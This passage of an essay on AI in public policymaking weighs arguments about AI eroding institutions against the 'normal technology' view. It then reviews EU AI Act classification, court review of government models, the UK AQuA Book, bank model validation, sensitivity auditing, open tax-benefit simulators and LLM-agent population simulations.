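In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the more immediate claim that AI weakens institutions such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that these institutions work because people in them develop expertise, argue with one another and take responsibility for decisions. AI, they say, erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from each other. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* explains that they think the damage usually comes from AI working as intended, so better accuracy would not prevent it. The Berkman Klein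 Center's summary, also titled *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), quotes their warning that without rules "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

The experiments support part of this argument, since people sometimes give up correct judgements because of AI advice and may lose skills. But the claim that AI will destroy institutions goes much further than the evidence. Pakistan's courts resolved more cases with no measured loss of quality, and the judges' training steered them towards uses of AI that left the judging to them. A decline in expertise would take years to appear in appeal rates, however, so Hartzog and Silbey's prediction has not yet had a proper test.

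### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. They argue that getting organisations to change how they work takes longer than inventing AI methods or building useful products, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

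This would give institutions time to learn from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without understanding everything it does. People already control machines stronger than themselves by limiting what the machines can do, monitoring them and shutting them down when something goes wrong. The essay predicts that more and more human work will consist of this kind of control. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, but they regard these as problems that societies can address through ordinary politics and regulation.

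Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where the people who choose a model don't suffer from its mistakes. An airline that crashes planes loses customers, which gives it a reason to be careful. But when the Canadian government set the cod quota too high, fishing communities suffered most of the harm. Civil servants' informal use of AI also suggests that it can enter an institution without the slow approval process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They would distinguish between trying a tool and depending on it for important decisions, and such dependence still seems rare in policy simulation. Their argument is mainly about how quickly institutions adopt new AI capabilities, so the rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't settle the dispute.

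### What evidence would separate these views?

All sides can accept that officials sometimes defer too much. They disagree about whether institutions recover, so another experiment showing excessive deference would not help much. Researchers could instead plant errors in a simulator's output every year and record what share the officials catch. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, that share should keep falling, even in bodies that train their staff well. If AI is a normal technology, the share may fall at first but should rise again once a few embarrassing failures have led to better procedures. The Pakistani experiment could also be extended to test how well the judges decide cases without JudgeGPT after five years.

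Institutions' responses to failures would also be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that a ministry whose simulator had badly misjudged a reform would restrict its use or bring back human review. Kulveit and colleagues would expect pressure to keep using it, because returning to slower methods would put the ministry at a disadvantage. A record of 50 such failures, unlike a single case, would show which response was more common. It would need to include minor failures, since a scandal can force a government to act even if it would usually keep using the simulator.

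Economic figures are the most useful for testing the broader argument about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. If that share fell sharply and governments came to depend on taxing AI profits, we could check whether governments also became less responsive to voters. If they remained as responsive, a central step in the argument would be wrong. But stable figures over the next few years would be little evidence either way, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity. Their theory would be easier to test if they said how soon the labour share should fall, and by how much.

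## What rules apply, and which remedies could work?

Few laws deal with policy simulators directly. The strictest parts of the EU's AI Act cover decisions about individuals, so they probably don't apply to most models of whole populations. American courts can strike down an agency's rule if the agency can't defend the model behind it, while Britain relies mainly on guidance for officials. Of the remedies that regulators and researchers propose, independent checks and public access have been in use the longest. Both have helped in some cases, but only when someone had the skill, time and authority to use them.

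### Does the EU AI Act cover models of populations?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Developers must manage the risks of these systems, document how they work, test their accuracy, and design them so that overseers can stay alert to automation bias. A ministry that bought a simulator would benefit from these requirements only if the simulator counted as AI and its purpose was on the Act's high-risk list.

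According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the AI Act. A program that only carries out rules written by people, such as the simplest tax and benefit microsimulation, probably doesn't count, but a simulator with LLM agents almost certainly does.

The high-risk list covers specific uses in eight areas, including education, policing and migration. The entry closest to the welfare ministry's simulator covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether a person is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Estimating the cost of a 50p withdrawal rate doesn't involve judging individual claims.

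The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw this line most clearly for migration. A system that forecasts migration from aggregate data falls outside the relevant high-risk entry, provided nobody applies its results to identifiable people. But if border guards use the same data to flag a named traveller because people on that route often overstay, the whole set-up is high-risk, even if ordinary rule-based software does the flagging.

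By the same reasoning, a simulator that predicts how different types of household will respond to a benefit cut is not high-risk. It would become high-risk if caseworkers used a family's type to decide what that family receives, even if an official had the final say. The law firm Freshfields also concludes from the European Commission's examples that a system is high-risk when it materially influences decisions affecting individuals. A court could still disagree. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

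The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says it is unclear whether the amendment changes the dates for public bodies.

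A tool that helps assess a single benefit claim must meet every high-risk requirement, while a simulator used to plan a benefit cut for a million families may not have to meet any. One reason for treating them differently is that parliament votes on the cut but not on individual claims, though this reason is weak if parliament can't check the simulator.

### Reviewing the models behind laws and regulations

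The European Commission keeps an inventory, called MIDAS, of the models it uses to prepare policy, and opened it to the public in late 2020. Each entry describes what a model does, its data and assumptions, and which impact assessments (studies of a proposed law's likely effects) have used it. In 2019 Commission researchers found that about 16% of the more than 1,000 impact assessments since 2003 had used a model.

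The inventory is most useful against shared errors, because someone who finds a mistake in a model can look up which proposals depended on it. But an entry describes a model without testing it, and legislators don't have to follow the modelling. In a 2010 case about a fuel additive, the EU Court of Justice held that an impact assessment does not bind the European Parliament or the member states' ministers.

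American courts have more power over models. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they can set aside a federal agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), an appeals court upheld the pollution limits that an agency had set for power stations with the help of a computer model. The judges accepted such models provided that the agency discloses its data and assumptions, takes public comments and admits uncertainty, and that responsibility stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

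Agencies that don't do this can lose in court. In 1994 the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's classification of a chemical as high-risk because the agency's generic model of how pollution spreads did not fit the way the chemical behaves. In 2007 it struck down a rule that let truck drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel instead of 10. The agency had modeled how fatigue causes crashes without letting the public comment on its method or explaining crucial parts of it.

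That December, the agency published an explanation and brought back the 11-hour limit. Court review made the agency show its reasoning but didn't change the policy. The main objection to such review is delay, since agencies that expect a lawsuit may avoid updating their rules at all. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions. The Act covers agencies but not Congress, so nobody can use it to overturn a tax law on the grounds that the Congressional Budget Office's estimate was poor.

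### The West Coast franchise and the AQuA Book

Britain's guidance on models grew out of an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin Trains to run the West Coast main line. Bidders had to provide a financial guarantee based on how risky their bid was, and officials calculated it with a model the department had built for another purpose. The model's results were in constant prices, but officials treated them as cash amounts. With inflation at 3%, £100 million in today's prices is £134 million in cash after ten years, so the guarantees were too low. Officials then departed from the model's figures in ways they had not told bidders to expect.

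Virgin went to court, and in October the government cancelled the award, which cost taxpayers at least £50 million. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the government's models and found more than 500 that were critical to departments' work. The review led to the first AQuA Book in 2015. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), covers all government analysis, including AI.

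Its central rule is that someone other than the analyst must check the work. The same person may commission and approve the analysis, but nobody may be both its analyst and its "assurer", however small the job. Analysts should also keep a log that records each assumption, who made it and why, who signed it off and how much it affects the result. An independent assurer might well have asked whether the West Coast figures included inflation. With a good log, the welfare officials in the first example could have found out why their simulator gave £19 million rather than £14 million, even ten years later.

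The AQuA Book is not a law, but officials must follow its "shall" requirements. They may depart from a "should" if they explain why. The top official in each department is accountable for having proper checks in place, and the department remains responsible for the quality of models that contractors build. But a citizen who loses money because of a bad model has no obvious way to enforce these rules.

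The 2025 edition adds advice on "black box" models, including most AI and any proprietary model whose workings are secret. Departments have to assess the risk of using one as they would for any other model. If they can't reduce a high risk, they must consider giving up the analysis. The advice on reducing the risk is weaker, and mostly acknowledges that transparency and suitable experts will be hard to find.

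Evidence that the guidance works is mixed. In 2022 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that practice had improved since the Macpherson review but still had significant weaknesses. The following year the Department for Education discovered that an error with pupil numbers, which its checks had missed, had led it to promise English schools about £370 million too much. The department then published an independent review of what went wrong.

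The most promising practice in the AQuA Book addresses the loss of skills. The energy department runs training sessions in which analysts from across government look for faults deliberately planted in a model. Recording the share they find each year would turn these sessions into the planted-error test described earlier.

### Independent checks in banking

Banks have had stricter rules on models than ministries have. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance that told banks to keep a list of their models and have them checked by people who did not build them. The checkers examine whether a model's theory makes sense, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. The regulators called this "effective challenge" and said the checkers need the competence to find problems, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. Banks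 also have to check models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal everything about them. The Bank of England's regulatory arm introduced similar expectations for British banks in 2024.

For a finance ministry, this would mean a separate team with the power to stop colleagues from using a simulator, and an outside supervisor with the staff to inspect that team's work. Most ministries lack such a supervisor.

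These checks failed at JPMorgan Chase within a year of the American guidance. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the reported risk fell by about half. The bank's independent reviewers had approved the model in a hurry, under pressure from people who wanted its lower risk figure. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look half as volatile as they were. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio.

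Some banks have also gamed the rules that let them use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold as protection against losses. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks with this permission systematically understated risk, especially when they had more to gain. A government trying to meet a fiscal target has a similar incentive to prefer the model that predicts a lower deficit, which is a good argument for having people outside the ministry check its models.

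Independent checking is also harder in government. A bank can compare the defaults it predicted with those that occurred. A ministry can check its forecast of next year's benefit spending in the same way, but not its estimate of a reform's effect, because it never observes what would have happened without the reform. The independent team would have to check that estimate against trials, second models and evidence from past reforms.

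### Sensitivity auditing

Independent checkers can confirm that a calculation is correct but miss that it answers the wrong question. In 2013 the statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed "sensitivity auditing" to address this problem. It builds on sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's result changes when its assumptions change.

Suppose a reform makes 200,000 more households eligible for a benefit. The ministry's best guess is that 65% will claim it, at an average of £100 each, which would cost £13 million a month. But the share who claim could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the average monthly payment anywhere from £80 to £120.

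| What the analyst varies | Lowest monthly cost | Highest monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share who claim | £10 million | £16 million |
| Average payment | £10.4 million | £15.6 million |
| Both at once | £8 million | £19.2 million |

An analyst who varies one assumption at a time will report too narrow a range of results. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want modellers to vary all the uncertain assumptions together.

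Auditors then look beyond the calculation. They look for unwritten assumptions and check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty to make the result look firm, or exaggerated it to discredit the result. They ask whether the mathematics is there to inform or to impress, and whether the model suits the decision. Asking this last question would have exposed the problem with AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen model, which was good enough for national estimates but not for deciding individual permits.

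The Commission's guidance on impact assessments recommends sensitivity auditing, but the evidence for it consists of case studies. In one, Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres re-examined the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change. They concluded that its estimates were too uncertain to support its comparison of costs and benefits. This shows that an audit can find understated weaknesses in a respected report, but not that governments make better decisions after an audit.

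The technique is also easy to abuse, because every model has questionable assumptions and a lobby that dislikes a forecast can always find some and demand a delay. One protection is to audit the alternative just as thoroughly, even when it is a minister's unmodelled belief that doing nothing would be cheaper.

### Letting outsiders run the model

Publishing a simulator addresses a different failure, in which only the government can test its own claims. English law already sometimes requires this. In 2006 NICE, the body that advises the health service on which drugs to fund, restricted an Alzheimer's treatment based on a spreadsheet model. It had given the drug's maker a read-only copy. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair, because the company needed a working version to see how the result changed under other assumptions.

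France has gone further by publishing the source code of the program that calculates income tax. The tax authority initially refused a researcher's request for the program. In 2015 the commission that oversees access to official documents sided with the researcher, and the authority published the code in April 2016. A law passed later that year confirmed that the public can request the source code of government software, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

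Outsiders still couldn't use the published code to reproduce tax bills, because the authority had written it in its own programming language, dating from around 1990, and had withheld part of the system for security reasons. In 2021 the computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko described how they had reconstructed the missing part and built a modern tool to run the code, which they tested against the authority's private test cases. They also reported that the authority had been losing the expertise to maintain its own system. The authority began working with them to replace the old tool. Openness helped the authority recover some of its grasp of the system, but this took five years, unusually skilled volunteers and the authority's cooperation.

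A team at the French National Assembly launched LexImpact in 2019 to let legislators simulate policy changes. It uses OpenFisca, an open-source model of French taxes and benefits. In the first version, a member of parliament could open the article of the tax code that sets income tax rates, type in a new rate or threshold, and see what example households would pay. Members and their staff could also see the estimated effect on the national budget. The team later added other taxes and state grants to local councils.

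A member could therefore test an amendment without asking the finance ministry or alerting it in advance. In Britain, anyone can do much the same with PolicyEngine. Dutch members of parliament, by contrast, had to send CPB written questions about the coalition's plans.

LexImpact's basic estimates assume that people don't change their behaviour. Estimates for the whole population need confidential household data, so the public version originally showed results only for example households. The French constitution also bars members of parliament from proposing amendments that increase public spending and requires them to offset any loss of revenue, so a member may have an excellent estimate for an amendment that the rules don't allow. There seems to be no published study of whether LexImpact has changed which amendments pass.

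Open models have other drawbacks. Well-funded lobbies can run thousands of versions of a reform and publicise the one that suits them, just as a ministry can. A public simulator of how immigrants respond to policy would also help anyone who wanted to drive them out. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code and assumptions of tax and benefit models, and let accredited researchers and parliamentary staff use the confidential data in a secure setting.

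### Three preconditions for simulating people

The people a simulator represents usually have no say in it, even if its code is public. Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using LLM-agent simulations in policymaking.

The first is that governments must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Luo and colleagues would let such a simulation play a significant role in a decision only if its developers had calibrated it with data collected jointly with the group, tested it against the group's own accounts of their experience and disclosed which differences within the group it can't capture. If that isn't possible, the group should be left out of the simulation and the omission noted prominently in the official record.

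This responds to a real problem, as the earlier example of a work ban on asylum seekers showed. But leaving a group out can also harm its members. If a ministry removed disabled claimants from its simulator because it couldn't validate their behaviour, the forecast would reflect only other people, and a warning in the record might not stop ministers from acting on the forecast. It might be better to keep the group in and show a wide range of possible results.

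Under the second precondition, governments may not simulate people without their participation. Those affected would help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model. Later they would receive the results in plain language and could formally dispute them. Luo and colleagues do not think it is enough to ask for comments once the model is finished.

The stadium evacuation project shows why this could help. The researchers discovered that their model lacked families only when they watched a ceremony, and a few parents could have told them months earlier.

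Luo and colleagues go too far, though, when they count any difference between the simulation and a community's account as a failure of the model. People often mispredict their own behaviour, like the heirs who expected to keep their parents' wealth manager. A difference is a good reason to investigate, but either the simulation or the account could be wrong. Participation also takes time and money, and the volunteers may not be typical of the community.

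The third precondition is accountability. The official record would list who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioner would not control the validation, and people harmed by a decision would have a defined way to challenge the simulation. Luo and colleagues point out that American discrimination law usually requires a decision that people can trace to somebody, and undisclosed design choices in a simulator make decisions difficult to trace.

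To make this practical, they call on developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". Each report would cover who built the simulator, whom they consulted, how they validated it and who is qualified to interpret its results. Developers would update it with the simulator's successes and failures in use. The reports would help most where users forget a simulator's assumptions or vendors keep their methods secret. For example, a ministry could require a report before buying from a company such as Aaru, which sells synthetic populations but does not disclose how it builds them.

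The reports would be voluntary, so a developer might describe its successes in more detail than its failures. Luo and colleagues think voluntary rules could work because few people build or use such simulators. That may be true among academics, but companies compete for clients and have more to hide. No government is known to have adopted all three preconditions together, so there is no evidence yet on whether they prevent harm or what they cost.

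### Combining citizens' and experts' judgments with simulation

Software that searches for the best policy, like the AI Economist's planner, needs a formula to maximise. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) try to make the choice of that formula transparent. They tested their method on three harms that generative AI might cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

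Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. There were 31 for political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A genetic algorithm searched these combinations by repeatedly mixing the best ones found so far and making small random changes. It gave each combination a score:

*score = α × M − β × C + γ × D*

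*M* is how much the measures reduce the harm. To estimate it, one language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. Another, imitating ratings from members of the public, then rated how severe the harm was in each version and how many people it affected. *C* is the cost, as judged by experts, and *D* is how strongly the public supports the measures. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each of these matters, and a policymaker must choose them before the search begins.

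The choice of weights made a large difference. The table shows averages over the three harms, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What counts | Measures selected | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Three measures reduced the rated severity almost as much as eleven, so a government might get most of the benefit without passing all eleven. Expert judgment was also necessary, because in the runs that ignored cost, two thirds of the selected policies included at least one measure that an expert had judged unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

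The formula adds up the costs of the measures but averages their public support, which is easy to miss. Disclosure by news publishers costs 1 and scores 19.7 for support. Adding a rule that gives people more control over their social media feeds, which costs 1.75 and scores 14.7, raises the total cost to 2.75 and lowers average support to 17.2. The extra rule therefore worsens the policy's score on both cost and support, even though people like it. This helps explain why equal weights usually produced a policy with only one measure.

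The estimate of harm is the weakest part. It depends on how bad a rewritten story seems, so a measure that sounds reassuring can score well even if it would fail in practice. The model's severity ratings matched people's average ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79 on the test stories. But in the larger set of stories used to develop the model, individual raters hardly agreed with one another. Averaging hides that disagreement, which politicians often have to resolve.

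Barnett and colleagues describe the method as a starting point for deliberation, not a replacement for policymakers. They acknowledge that they acted as the expert panel themselves, that the public ratings did not come from a representative sample, and that no policymaker has tried the method. Each run took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, so a proper test would be affordable. A government could give one citizens' jury the algorithm's suggestions and another only the list of measures, then have independent experts judge both juries' choices without knowing which jury had the suggestions.
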